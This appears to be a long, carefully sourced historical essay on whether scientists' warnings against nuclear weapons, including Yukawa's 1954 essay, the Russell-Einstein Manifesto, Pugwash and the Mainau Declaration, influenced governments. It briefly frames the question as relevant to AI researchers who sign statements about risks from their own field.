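# Scientists' Public Declarations Against Weapons Programmes: Whether They Moved Governments, and What Follows for AI Researchers

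## Three warnings and how to tell whether a government listened

Since the start of the nuclear age, scientists have sometimes warned the public about a weapon that their own field had made possible. These open declarations are signed statements addressed to governments or the public, unlike the advice scientists give officials in private. The best-known examples date from 1954 and 1955, soon after the hydrogen bomb arrived, and in 1963 the main nuclear powers agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear test. People still disagree about how much the warnings contributed to that agreement. Some think they worked through public opinion. Others credit private talks between scientists from rival states, or think that governments acted for their own reasons, or that scientists who refused weapons work did more than those who signed. The dispute matters again because researchers in artificial intelligence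 (AI) now sign statements about the dangers of their own field, many while working for the companies that build the systems.

### The Bravo test and the Lucky Dragon

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima drew its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light hydrogen nuclei, and can be made far more powerful. Fallout is the radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion. Its amount depends partly on whether the fireball touches the ground and on the bomb's design. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* explains that a bomb that gets less of its energy from fission leaves less long-lived radioactivity.

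On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, its scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT). The yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to the fusion fuel, lithium deuteride, which contributed far more energy than the scientists expected. The full explanation is still classified, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

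Bravo went off at the surface of a coral reef. The fireball sucked up about ten million tons of pulverised coral and coated it with fission products. Much of it soon fell on the surrounding ocean and islands. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test of October 1961 was more than three times as powerful but produced much less fallout, because its fireball never reached the ground.

The Japanese fishing boat *Fukuryu Maru* (Lucky Dragon) was working 14 miles outside the zone that the US Navy had declared dangerous. Radioactive ash contaminated all 23 of its crew. Later research put their exposure at 290 roentgens, while the US Atomic Energy Commission's limit for its own staff was 3.9. After the boat reached its home port on 14 March, Washington could no longer keep the accident secret. One crewman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver ailments that the radiation may have worsened. The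 fallout also sickened Marshall Islanders, and the United States evacuated 236 of them, some only after two days.

On 31 March the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, tried to calm the press. Nieman Reports recounts that when a reporter asked how big a hydrogen bomb could be, Strauss said one could take out a city. When asked how big a city, he said, "Any city."

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1954 | Bravo test; Hideki Yukawa's essay in a Japanese newspaper |
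| July 1955 | Russell-Einstein Manifesto |
| 1957 | First Pugwash conference |
| November 1958 to September 1961 | Testing moratorium: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain pause their tests without a binding treaty |
| February 1960 | France, which is outside the moratorium, explodes its first nuclear device |
| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground |
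| October 1964 | China explodes its first nuclear device |
| 1970 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, comes into force |
| 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the ABM Treaty, which limits defences against ballistic missiles |

### An essay, an appeal and a series of meetings

Within weeks of the Bravo test, Hideki Yukawa, a physicist and Japan's first Nobel laureate, published a newspaper essay on what atomic power meant for humankind. He wrote it alone and for Japanese readers.

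The philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein, who had died that April, and other eminent scientists had endorsed it. The manifesto called on governments to renounce nuclear weapons as part of a general reduction of armaments, and on humankind to renounce war, according to the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* (2023).

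The Pugwash conferences, which took up the Manifesto's concerns, began in 1957 and continue today. Pugwash describes them as meetings of scientists, scholars and policy specialists who attend in a personal capacity, and most of the discussion is private.

The three warnings had little in common as ways of influencing governments, although people often treat them as one movement and some of the same people took part in more than one. An essay by one man can change what readers think, and perhaps through them what a government finds it safe to do. A joint appeal adds the weight of its signatories and puts a demand to governments directly. A private meeting can do neither, since the public does not hear it, but it lets a scientist in Moscow pass a technical proposal to a scientist in Washington who knows a government official. Pugwash is therefore not an open declaration by the definition above.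 Newspapers and opinion polls record how an essay or appeal was received, while the only evidence of a private conversation's effect may be the participants' recollections.

### What it takes to move a government

A declaration moves a government if it causes the government to act differently, or earlier, than it otherwise would have. Judging this requires comparing what happened with a course of events that nobody observed. If a government did what the signatories wanted but would have done so anyway, the declaration did not move it. An appeal can also fail in its main demand and still have an effect, if things would have gone worse without it.

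A declaration can matter a good deal even if it only brings forward a ban that was certain to come. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union together exploded 117 nuclear devices in the atmosphere. At that rate, bringing a ban forward by a single year would have prevented more than a hundred such explosions.

Bravo makes the comparison especially hard. Yukawa's essay and the Manifesto both responded to the hydrogen bomb, and the Manifesto mentions the fishermen who fell ill after Bravo. But the test also alarmed people who had read neither. On 20 April 1954 representatives of the Marshall Islanders asked the United Nations for a halt to the tests, and by the end of that month the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. Both demands came more than a year before the Manifesto. The National Security Archive and Los Alamos National Laboratory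 each connect the outcry over Bravo to the 1963 treaty without relying on a scientists' declaration to explain it. Anyone who credits the declarations has to show that they had an effect beyond the accident's.

It also matters which kind of government response a claim of influence refers to. Responses fall into roughly four levels: official statements, a pause, a binding treaty and abandonment of the weapon.

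A verbal response is the easiest kind for a government to give. The Marshall Islanders asked for an end to the nuclear tests or, failing that, for precautions and compensation. In their draft reply, the Atomic Energy Commission and the State Department called these suggestions "eminently reasonable" but defended the tests as serving peace and security. The tests continued.

A pause in testing is a bigger concession, but a government can end it at will and can prepare for it by testing faster beforehand. The notes to *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), date the moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961. The number of nuclear explosions worldwide rose from 55 in 1957 to 116 in 1958, fell to zero in 1959, and reached 178 in 1962. Much of the testing that would have happened during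 the moratorium may have happened before or after it instead.

A binding treaty makes it harder for a government to reverse course, but treaties also lapse. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Giving up a weapon is the rarest response. The three states that had nuclear weapons in 1955 still have them. South Africa, which built six bombs and dismantled them in the early 1990s, is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it made itself.

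### Which evidence counts

Timing is the easiest thing to check, and it is better at ruling causes out than at establishing them. The moratorium began a little over three years after the Manifesto, and the treaty came just over eight years after it, so the Manifesto could have influenced both. But much else changed in those eight years, including new leaders, new ways of detecting tests, and several near-disasters in foreign policy.

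Internal records are stronger evidence, because officials wrote them for one another and had less reason to posture. A memorandum of 30 April 1954 from Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, shows that, two months after Bravo, the Joint Chiefs rejected proposals for a test moratorium. They believed that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons and that Moscow could use a moratorium to catch up, by breaking or abandoning it. They granted that a moratorium might bring political benefits, but thought these would be fleeting, "whereas the military disadvantages would be far-reaching". So the outcry had led the chiefs to consider a moratorium but had not, by that date, persuaded them to support one.

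Other papers in the National Security Archive's collection show that the same government made smaller concessions. It enlarged the danger zone tenfold, to 570,000 square miles, and in January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million in compensation. Neither was a step towards a test ban. A government under pressure can often make an easier concession than the one its critics want.

The records are also incomplete. Radford's memorandum gives the view of the military chiefs, who did not make the final decision. Some documents on testing in the Marshall Islands that the US Department of Energy declassified in the 1990s were reclassified in the early 2000s. A declaration's absence from the available files is therefore only moderate evidence against its influence.

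Leaders' own accounts are direct evidence of motive, but their reliability depends on when and to whom the leader was speaking. A remark made in a private meeting before the decision is much stronger evidence than a speech at the signing ceremony, where every leader claims to want peace. The strongest evidence is an admission that reflects badly on the speaker, such as a president complaining to aides that protest has left no choice.

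One can also look for similar warnings that failed. In a London lecture in 1946, according to RUSI's *Introducing the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in the Modern World*, Russell warned that war now meant "sooner or later, universal death", a phrase that returned in the Manifesto nine years later. No government stopped building bombs after the lecture. If a similar message from the same man preceded an arms race in one case and a test ban in another, the message alone cannot explain the ban. Something that changed in between must be part of the explanation: the hydrogen bomb, a Soviet arsenal, the fallout, or perhaps the famous co-signatories. Studies that start from a successful treaty and work backwards to earlier appeals will tend to miss such cases.

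Memoirs and prize citations are weak evidence by comparison. Joseph Rotblat, who signed the Manifesto and founded Pugwash, later wrote that there was no doubt of its influence on public perceptions of nuclear war, and regarded the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the most significant act to which it had contributed. Rotblat knew at first hand what the scientists had done, but not what went on inside the governments that negotiated the treaty, and participants see their own efforts more clearly than other people's. Journalists make similar claims. A science reporter writing in Nieman Reports thinks that the answer Strauss gave in 1954 "most likely influenced" humanity's decision not to destroy itself. The citation for the Nobel Peace Prize that Rotblat and Pugwash shared in 1995 honours "their efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms" but makes no finding about results. Such sources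 are useful for establishing who met whom and when, and can help a historian decide which files to open.

### Two demands against the numbers

Warhead and test counts cannot show who moved whom, but they do show which demands governments met.

The Manifesto made the larger demand. Around the time it appeared, the world had some 2,600 to 3,300 nuclear warheads. *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, a table on the Atomic Archive history site, lists 2,632 for 1955, and CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* lists 3,267; they differ only in the American figure. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, puts the peak at about 70,300 in 1986, more than twenty times the 1955 level. It estimates 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, still about four times that level. SIPRI publishes the same figure, but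 Kristensen and Korda also write SIPRI's estimates, so this is not independent confirmation.

The test ban did not stop the growth of the American stockpile, which continued for four more years and peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2024). Most of the worldwide reduction came in the 1990s, as the Cold War ended, some forty years after the Manifesto. Fewer warheads do not mean proportionally less danger, because today's forces are vastly more capable than those of the 1950s, as Kristensen and colleagues caution. The number of warheads available for military use has begun to rise again. War has not ended either. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, has attacked Ukraine with the conventional version of a missile also built to carry nuclear warheads.

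The demand for an end to testing was narrower and much more successful. The table below adds up the yearly figures that Fedchenko compiled for SIPRI. "Atmospheric" includes a few underwater tests, and the 1945 figures include the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* leaves out. Because the data are annual, the table divides the tests at the end of 1963 rather than at the signing of the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August.

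| | Atmospheric, to end of 1963 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 457 | 0 | 136 | 1,199 |
| France and China | 4 | 69 | 5 | 177 |
| India, Pakistan, North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All states | 461 | 69 | 141 | 1,387 |

The three original signatories set off 457 atmospheric explosions before the treaty and none after it. France and China did not sign, and they continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The signatories moved their tests underground and tested more often, averaging about 41 explosions a year from 1964 to 1992, when the last of them stopped, compared with about 31 a year from 1945 to 1963, although they never again came near the 177 of 1962. The United Nations notes that a fully contained underground explosion gives off negligible fallout compared with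 one in the atmosphere.

The treaty therefore did a lot to reduce fallout but very little to slow the arms race. Governments might have accepted that bargain because the public was alarmed about radioactive ash, or because they wanted to keep developing weapons and had found they could test them underground. The totals fit both explanations equally well, and only evidence about how the governments reached their decisions can show which is right.

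## Public warnings and public opinion: Yukawa in Japan

Japan in 1954 is a good place to look for evidence that scientists' warnings move governments through public opinion. The public was frightened, the country had an elected government, and Hideki Yukawa, the physicist who spoke out, was a national hero. But Yukawa took up the subject reluctantly, and only after much of the country had done so.

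### A week in March

Yukawa returned to Japan in July 1953 after five years of research in the United States. On 21 March 1954, five days after newspapers broke the story of the *Lucky Dragon*, he travelled to Kochi in southern Japan, where parents at a village primary school had put up a bronze bust of him. Many men from Kochi fished the waters around the American test site. Ohkubo (2022), in *The Visit of Prof. Hideki Yukawa to Kochi to Attend the Unveiling*, reconstructs the visit from the local newspaper. At the station, reporters asked Yukawa about Bikini and about government money for a nuclear reactor. He replied that this was outside his research and he could not answer.

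The next evening about 2,000 people came to hear Yukawa at a public hall, and some 300 more listened to loudspeakers outside. He told them that plenty of people knew more about atomic energy than he did. He said it might seem selfish and irresponsible, but he wanted to leave the matter to others and get on with his own work. He had been more involved in the field than he implied. During the war he had joined a Japanese navy project on uranium, although *Yukawa Hideki*, a biographical essay by a physicist close to him, concludes that he made no direct contribution to the war effort.

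Yukawa got back to Kyoto on 24 March. According to his diary, he stayed at home on 28 March and wrote an article for the *Mainichi*, one of Japan's three largest newspapers. The paper ran it on the front page two days later.

The reason Yukawa changed his mind is uncertain. Ohkubo (2025), in *Professor Hideki Yukawa's Anguish and a Lifelong Decision During a Three-Day Visit*, argues that Yukawa made the decision in Kochi, on the night after the public lecture, and gives much of the credit to a reunion with old school friends and to his wife's support. The main evidence is a shift in tone when Yukawa told an audience of specialists on 23 March that he was determined to raise the atom as a child of peace. But no record of the reunion survives, Yukawa never wrote about the trip, and the remark may have referred only to peaceful uses of atomic energy. A simpler explanation is that newspapers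 covered Bikini every day and reporters kept asking him about it.

### What the essay asked for

The essay's title translates as "Atomic Energy and the Turning Point for Mankind". Yukawa compared atomic power to a wild beast that its keepers could no longer fully control, and wrote that protecting humankind from it must come before every other goal. *Hideki Yukawa's Words about Nuclear Power Development -2-* (2011), a blog post that paraphrases the essay, adds that he saw the fates of people in different countries as tightly linked. He felt a special responsibility as a scientist and felt the danger more closely as a Japanese, but he thought he could still consider the problem as a member of the human race.

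None of the passages that Ohkubo quotes from the essay names a government, calls for an end to testing or proposes a treaty. The essay made no specific request that a government could grant or refuse, so it could work only by changing what its readers would tolerate, and its influence is hard to judge.

Yukawa soon went further, speaking about atomic energy to the general council of the ruling Liberal Party on 2 April and giving an interview to the Associated Press on 15 April. The *Asahi* newspaper ran the interview under a headline saying that he could no longer keep silent, and *The New York Times* reported that Japan's top physicist had come out against the bomb tests. In the interview Yukawa appealed to the Soviet Union, Britain and other powers as well as the United States. His most concrete complaint was that knowing more about the timing of the test and the size of the danger area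 would have helped the Japanese a great deal. But by 20 March Washington had already promised to give warning before the next test.

### Tuna, signatures and Geiger counters

Most people in Japan had a more immediate reason for alarm than Yukawa's writing. Contaminated tuna had reached the markets, and customers stopped buying it. On 30 March, the day Yukawa's essay appeared, the health ministry set a limit for radioactivity in fish landed at Japanese ports. By November the authorities had dumped more than 450 tons of fish, according to Tokyo Tech Museum and Archives' *Scientist Yasushi Nishiwaki in the Nuclear Age*. Highly radioactive rain had also fallen on Kyoto in May.

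That same month, a petition against the hydrogen bomb began in Suginami, a ward of Tokyo. Nishimoto (1995), in *Radiation exposure at Bikini Atoll*, writes that housewives and fishmongers started it. Similar petition drives began around the country, some among scientists. At the Tokyo Institute of Technology, the plant physiologist Atsushi Takamiya led a petition that 81% of the university's members signed.

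Takekawa (2012), in *Drawing A Line Between Peaceful and Military Uses of Nuclear Power*, gives the national total as 14 million signatures just after the crewman Kuboyama died in September 1954, and more than 30 million, over a third of the population, by August 1955. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had not led to a comparable movement, at least partly because the American occupation had censored reports of the bombings until 1949. The Bikini accident happened less than two years after the occupation ended, when the Japanese could finally protest.

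The scientists who measured the contamination provided evidence that neither Yukawa nor the petitioners could. On 16 March the city of Osaka asked Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist at its medical college, to check the central fish market. His Geiger counter beeped violently when he pointed it at the tuna. He took a night train to the *Lucky Dragon*'s home port, measured the radiation on the boat the next day, and wrote at once to the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission to ask which radioactive substances the bomb had produced, so that doctors could treat the crew. He got no reply. A University of Tokyo laboratory under Kenjiro Kimura identified nearly 30 of the substances itself in about a month.

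One of the isotopes in the fallout, uranium-237, showed how the bomb worked. Fast neutrons from the fusion stage had split the atoms of a uranium jacket around the bomb, adding a third stage that greatly increased both the explosive force and the fallout. Joseph Rotblat worked this out after Nishiwaki handed him a memo at a conference in Belgium in August 1954. The US government had kept the third stage secret.

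Nishiwaki spent July to November of that year lecturing in ten European countries. According to *Late Japanese physicist stirred international opinion against nuclear weapons* (Mizukawa, 2015), petition groups in Osaka and local businesses gave about two million yen for the journey, so the popular movement helped pay for the scientific one. Nishiwaki made more specific requests than Yukawa had in his essay. In 1957, for example, he wrote to ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to declare that the Soviet Union would stop testing if the West did.

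### Resolutions for the UN, support for Washington

Japan's parliament, the Diet, made two decisions that spring that look contradictory. On 4 March, before anyone in Japan knew what had happened to the *Lucky Dragon*, it approved 235 million yen for nuclear reactor research, a sum chosen to match uranium-235. In early April, as the budget took effect, both houses passed resolutions urging the United Nations to promote a ban on nuclear weapons, international control of atomic energy and protection for people at risk from tests. The resolutions also endorsed peaceful uses of nuclear power.

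Few Japanese saw a contradiction between opposing the bomb and supporting nuclear power. Takekawa read the editorials of the three largest newspapers from 1945 to 1955 and found that they consistently separated the peaceful atom from the bomb, even at the height of the outcry over Bikini. Yukawa made the same distinction. The reactor vote is therefore poor evidence that the Diet ignored his warning, which in any case came later. But the vote took scientists by surprise, which shows how little politicians had consulted physicists. The Science Council, an official body representing Japan's scholars, unsuccessfully asked for an institute of nuclear physics in place of the reactor money.

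The cabinet was less responsive than the Diet. On 9 April, ten days after Yukawa's essay, Foreign Minister Katsuo Okazaki told the American-Japan Society that he had no intention of asking for a halt to the tests, which he called necessary for the security of free nations. Okazaki may have tailored the speech to his audience, but the government acted consistently with it over the following months.

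At the end of December the health ministry stopped inspecting fish. Nishiwaki and other scientists wrote to the ministry to object that it had published no scientific grounds for the decision. A week after the inspections stopped, Japan accepted the American payment of $2 million, or 720 million yen. Nishimoto calls it "consolation money", because the two governments set aside the question of legal responsibility. The 22 surviving crewmen received two million yen each, together about 6% of the total.

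### Inside the Atomic Energy Commission

In January 1956 Japan set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and Yukawa became a member. He now had an official say in nuclear policy, although only on civil uses. The chairman, Matsutaro Shoriki, owned the *Yomiuri*, the third of the big newspapers. That month he announced a plan to build nuclear power stations within five years and to conclude an atomic agreement with the United States.

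Yukawa thought this reckless. *Hideki Yukawa's Words about Nuclear Power Development -1-* (2011) quotes his warning, in the commission's monthly report for January 1957, that any decision on power reactors would shape the industry for a long time and required great caution. Elsewhere he complained that while some people were preparing to grow seedlings, others had suddenly turned up with cut flowers from a shop. He resigned in March 1957, officially because of his health, and Japan later bought its first commercial power reactor from Britain.

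Yukawa could not slow down the reactor programme, even as a Nobel laureate with a seat on the commission. His failure is limited evidence about weapons policy, where the stakes and the opponents were different. Scientists acting together had more success on civil policy. In the spring of 1954, physicists and the Science Council proposed that nuclear research should be peaceful and open, and that scientists should be treated democratically. The Atomic Energy Basic Law of December 1955 adopted versions of these principles.

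Yukawa had more freedom outside government. In May 1962 he launched the Kyoto Conference of Scientists, which he and the physicist Shinichiro Tomonaga intended as a Japanese version of Pugwash. Mizukawa, in *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*, reports that 21 people, including the novelist Yasunari Kawabata, signed the conference's statement against nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. They argued that rival states would keep adding to their retaliatory forces and that a misjudgement could then start a war. Five months later the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to such a war. Participants at a second meeting repeated the warning in May 1963, but Japan continued to rely on American nuclear weapons for protection.

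### Would Japan have reacted without him?

The best argument for Yukawa's importance starts with his reputation. The physicist Abraham Pais, who visited in 1953, described him as the most famous man in Japan after the emperor. Yukawa had lived in America until the summer before the accident and had always refused to talk about the bomb. This made him hard to dismiss as an agitator at a time when the US government was claiming that anti-American activists would exploit the accident. He also presented the issue as one of human survival, when much of the public discussion was about fish and compensation. And he spoke out about a month before the Suginami petition began, early enough to have encouraged it.

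The dates are mostly evidence against Yukawa's influence, though. The *Mainichi* called for international control of nuclear weapons on 17 March, when Yukawa was still avoiding the subject. On 26 March, four days before his essay, the *Yomiuri* demanded an immediate ban. An *Asahi* editorial of 3 April already discussed how to use a resolution on atomic control, so the Diet had probably begun work on it before the essay appeared. Neither Takekawa nor Nishimoto mentions Yukawa in describing how the petition started, and the fishmongers of Suginami already knew from their own sales that people weren't buying tuna.

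The accident would probably have produced both the resolutions and the petition without Yukawa. He may have made protest more respectable, but there is no direct evidence of how many people he persuaded. Nishiwaki's measurements were not indispensable either, since teams from three universities also went to examine the boat. His more distinctive contribution was to take the findings to Europe within months.

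The clearest changes were in Japan itself, where a mass movement formed against nuclear weapons and parliament stated its opposition to them. The cabinet's attitude may have softened later. In 1957 the government supported a tour of Eastern Europe by Nishiwaki, who was by then openly campaigning against the tests.

American testing changed very little. The United States enlarged the danger zone on 19 March 1954 and the next day promised to give warning of tests, before Yukawa had commented publicly on the bomb. It may not have kept that promise. In September Nishiwaki told an audience in Germany that weather data linked the radioactive rain of May to unannounced American tests. The testing moratorium began more than four years after Yukawa published his essay.

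The petition provoked an effort to change the public's mind about atomic energy, but the nuclear tests continued. Shoriki's right-hand man, Hidetoshi Shibata, later admitted that he had worked to promote peaceful nuclear power with an American who claimed to represent the White House, partly to weaken the movement against the bomb. In late 1955 the *Yomiuri* and the US Information Agency put on an "Atoms for Peace" exhibition in Tokyo that drew more than 360,000 people. Shibata's admission is good evidence that the petition worried people in power.

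## Public warnings and public opinion: the Russell-Einstein Manifesto

Hideki Yukawa wrote his 1954 essay alone and asked no government for anything specific. In July 1955 he and ten others, among them Communists and anti-Communists, signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which included a resolution addressed to the governments of the world. The manifesto reached a far larger audience than the essay. But governments could agree with its main demand without changing what they did, and scientists didn't organise a large petition against nuclear testing until two years later.

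### From a broadcast to a joint statement

Bertrand Russell and Joseph Rotblat met on 13 April 1954, when BBC television invited them to explain the hydrogen bomb. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had worked on the American bomb project during the war. On the programme he relied on public statements that made the new weapon sound "clean", because its extra force supposedly came from fusion. Later that year, he used Yasushi Nishiwaki's data to work out that the bomb in the Bravo test had been very dirty.

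Butcher (2014), in *Revisiting the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, recounts that John Cockcroft, a senior figure in Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, at first talked Rotblat out of publishing his findings. Cockcroft feared that the Americans would suspect Rotblat of using classified information. In February 1955 a misleading report from the US Atomic Energy Commission angered Rotblat enough to publish. The press covered his paper widely, and he came under attack in the House of Lords.

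Russell had already heard about the finding from Rotblat himself. According to Rotblat's *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), it alarmed Russell so much that he decided to make another broadcast. The BBC suggested that he debate a popular footballer to offset his gloom, but backed down when he refused. The broadcast, "Man's Peril", went out on 23 December 1954 to six or seven million listeners. In it, Russell tentatively proposed that neutral states set up a commission on the effects of nuclear war, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*.

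Max Born, a German physicist who had just won the Nobel Prize, suggested a joint statement by Nobel laureates. *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013) draws on Russell's correspondence to show that Born also saw a weakness in the plan. In January 1955, Born told Russell that the broadcast was "only a general warning" and that physicists needed to make more positive suggestions.

According to Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* (2001), Russell had thought that a scientists' statement would carry no weight in Russia unless only Communists and their sympathisers signed it. Then he received an appreciative letter from Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Nobel laureate and a Communist, and began to think that a statement might carry weight because its signatories disagreed about politics.

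Russell wrote to Albert Einstein on 11 February, and Einstein replied that he agreed with every word. Russell made the earliest draft by marking up a typescript of "Man's Peril". The final text begins by calling for a conference of scientists, which was Joliot-Curie's idea and later led to Pugwash. Einstein wrote on 11 April that he would gladly sign, and died a week later. Russell heard the news from the pilot on a flight from Rome to Paris and assumed his plan had collapsed, but he found Einstein's letter waiting at his hotel. McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* explains that Russell expected other scientists to sign more readily once Einstein had.

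### Eleven who signed and some who refused

Russell wanted famous signatories, but he cared even more about political balance. Of the eleven signatories, including Russell, nine were Nobel laureates and the other two were Rotblat and the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld. Infeld was the only one from a Communist country, and scientists in the Soviet Union and China refused to sign. The political variety therefore came largely from Western Communists, and some of the people Russell approached objected to including them.

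Nickerson has examined the letters from scientists who declined to sign. Several thought the statement contained nothing new. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked what relevant information it could contain when the perils were already common knowledge, and he worried that it might distract from a United Nations conference on atomic energy due that summer.

Edgar Adrian, a British physiologist, and Homi Bhabha, an Indian physicist, were both involved in studies of the effects of nuclear tests. Bhabha felt that signing the manifesto would prejudice the results, and Adrian wanted to remain free "to act as an impartial advisor". If they were right, scientists who sign a public declaration can lose some of their private influence.

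Others objected to appearing beside Communists. Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had helped discover nuclear fission, feared that it would harm a similar appeal he and Born were planning. The American chemist Harold Urey told Russell that he did not mind Communists from Communist countries but disliked those from democracies, and compared the matter to that of Benedict Arnold, the American general who changed sides in the War of Independence.

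Manne Siegbahn, a Swedish physicist, thought the Soviet side had misused peace resolutions as propaganda. He pointed out that Eisenhower and the Soviet leaders had all declared that they hated war, so asking them to settle their disputes peacefully would have little practical effect. Wolfgang Pauli, an Austrian physicist, doubted that scientists could move governments as an isolated group and thought they would need broader support. He gave this as a reason for not signing, but people who believe in the power of public opinion would say a declaration is one way to build that support.

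### What the Manifesto asked for

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Pugwash, 1955) warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". The signatories acknowledged that no expert was certain of the worst results. They did not think banning the weapons would be enough, because both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out. They said they would welcome an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, but "only as a first step" towards renouncing war.

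The manifesto's closing resolution asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes and to settle all their disputes peacefully. It set no deadline and proposed no treaty.

The Manifesto did not ask for an end to nuclear tests either, and Bone finds that Russell was reluctant at the time even to press for one. Russell was also suspicious of demands to ban the bomb, because the Soviet Union had more soldiers and renouncing nuclear weapons would have given it a military advantage. The treaty of 1963 partly met the requests that Nehru and the Marshall Islanders had made in 1954. If the Manifesto contributed to the treaty, it did so by alarming people and bringing scientists together, not by proposing the policy.

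The signatories could not keep Cold War diplomacy out of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. It mentions a "general reduction of armaments", and Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, added a note saying that the reduction must be balanced. Western governments wanted balanced cuts to offset the larger Soviet army, while Moscow wanted all the major powers to cut their forces by about a third.

Spaulding (2025), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, reads the document as a plea to humankind and not to any head of state. Much of the language fits that reading, but the resolution is addressed to governments, and Russell also sent the text to heads of state with a covering letter asking them to state their opinion publicly (*A statement on nuclear weapons*). The National WWII Museum points out that the Manifesto hardly touches on what ordinary readers should do or by what political means. Alarmed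 readers therefore had to find a cause elsewhere, which matters for any theory that the Manifesto worked through public opinion.

### The launch and the governments' replies

Russell feared that few journalists would come to the press conference, so he booked a small room at Caxton Hall in London. Word got out, and by Saturday 9 July he had moved the event to the largest hall, where reporters from many countries filled the seats. He had asked Rotblat to take the chair in case anyone asked technical questions about the bomb.

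Press coverage of the Manifesto was wide and mostly friendly. *The Times* of London carried the story on page 6. *The New York Times*, in an editorial that Pugwash quotes, said that worldwide war would now be suicide and thanked Russell "to the degree that he has waked us up". Rotblat recalls hundreds of supportive letters and telegrams. These show that the Manifesto encouraged sympathisers, but they are a poor measure of wider public opinion because people who disagree or don't care seldom write.

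The official replies were much thinner. The French embassy in London acknowledged receiving the text, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 64652* (2014), an entry in the catalogue of Russell's correspondence. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, gave a fuller answer on 14 July. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 64734* (2014) quotes him as saying that "only the abolition of war" could finally remove the perils facing mankind. This was close to what Russell had asked for, but Eden's government already believed that a war with the latest weapons would be futile. Britain tested its own hydrogen bombs in 1957, under Eden's successor, Harold Macmillan.

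The clearest American response was to a later letter that referred to the Manifesto. Russell and three others sent it in October 1955 to the American, Soviet, British and French foreign ministers, who were about to meet in Geneva. Bone reports that the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, replied after the talks had failed and blamed the failure on a belligerent speech by the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Russell privately felt "reluctantly compelled to agree". The reply shows that Dulles thought Russell worth answering, but it is not evidence that Russell had influenced him.

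A Soviet delegation attended a preliminary meeting of scientists in London in August 1955, so Moscow was at least willing to allow contact. The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, had already said publicly in March 1954 that another world war would destroy world civilisation. Rivals insisted that only capitalism would collapse, and the remark weakened Malenkov, who had to resign in February 1955. The public acknowledgement that the Manifesto requested therefore carried little political risk for Eden but had been risky for a Soviet leader.

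The leaders of the same four powers had agreed in May to hold the Geneva summit, so the Manifesto cannot have prompted that decision. The US State Department's *Diplomatic Exchanges and Multilateral Discussions* lists a top-secret letter about a possible meeting that Eden sent to Eisenhower early that month. The summit, the first such meeting since 1945, ran from 18 to 23 July and opened nine days after Russell's press conference. There is no clear sign that the Manifesto figured in the talks.

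One official response to the worry about fallout also came before the Manifesto. On 22 June the United States proposed pooling the world's knowledge of how radiation affects health, according to an American government chronology published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. This was a much easier concession than producing less fallout. The General Assembly later adopted a resolution in line with the proposal.

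### The Mainau Declaration and Pauling's petition

Hahn and Born released their own appeal on 15 July 1955, at a meeting of Nobel laureates by Lake Constance. The Mainau Declaration said that nations must renounce force as a last resort of policy or cease to exist. Eighteen laureates, including Yukawa, signed it at first, and the number later rose to 52.

The two appeals grew out of the same suggestion by Born. Nickerson shows that Born originally wanted signatories who were as neutral as possible in the Cold War. Infeld then persuaded him and Hahn to approach only non-Communist scholars in the West. This spared them the objection that had lost Russell several signatories, and they gathered far more laureates than he did. But a Soviet official could more easily dismiss an appeal signed only by Western scholars. Neither appeal asked governments for a particular measure.

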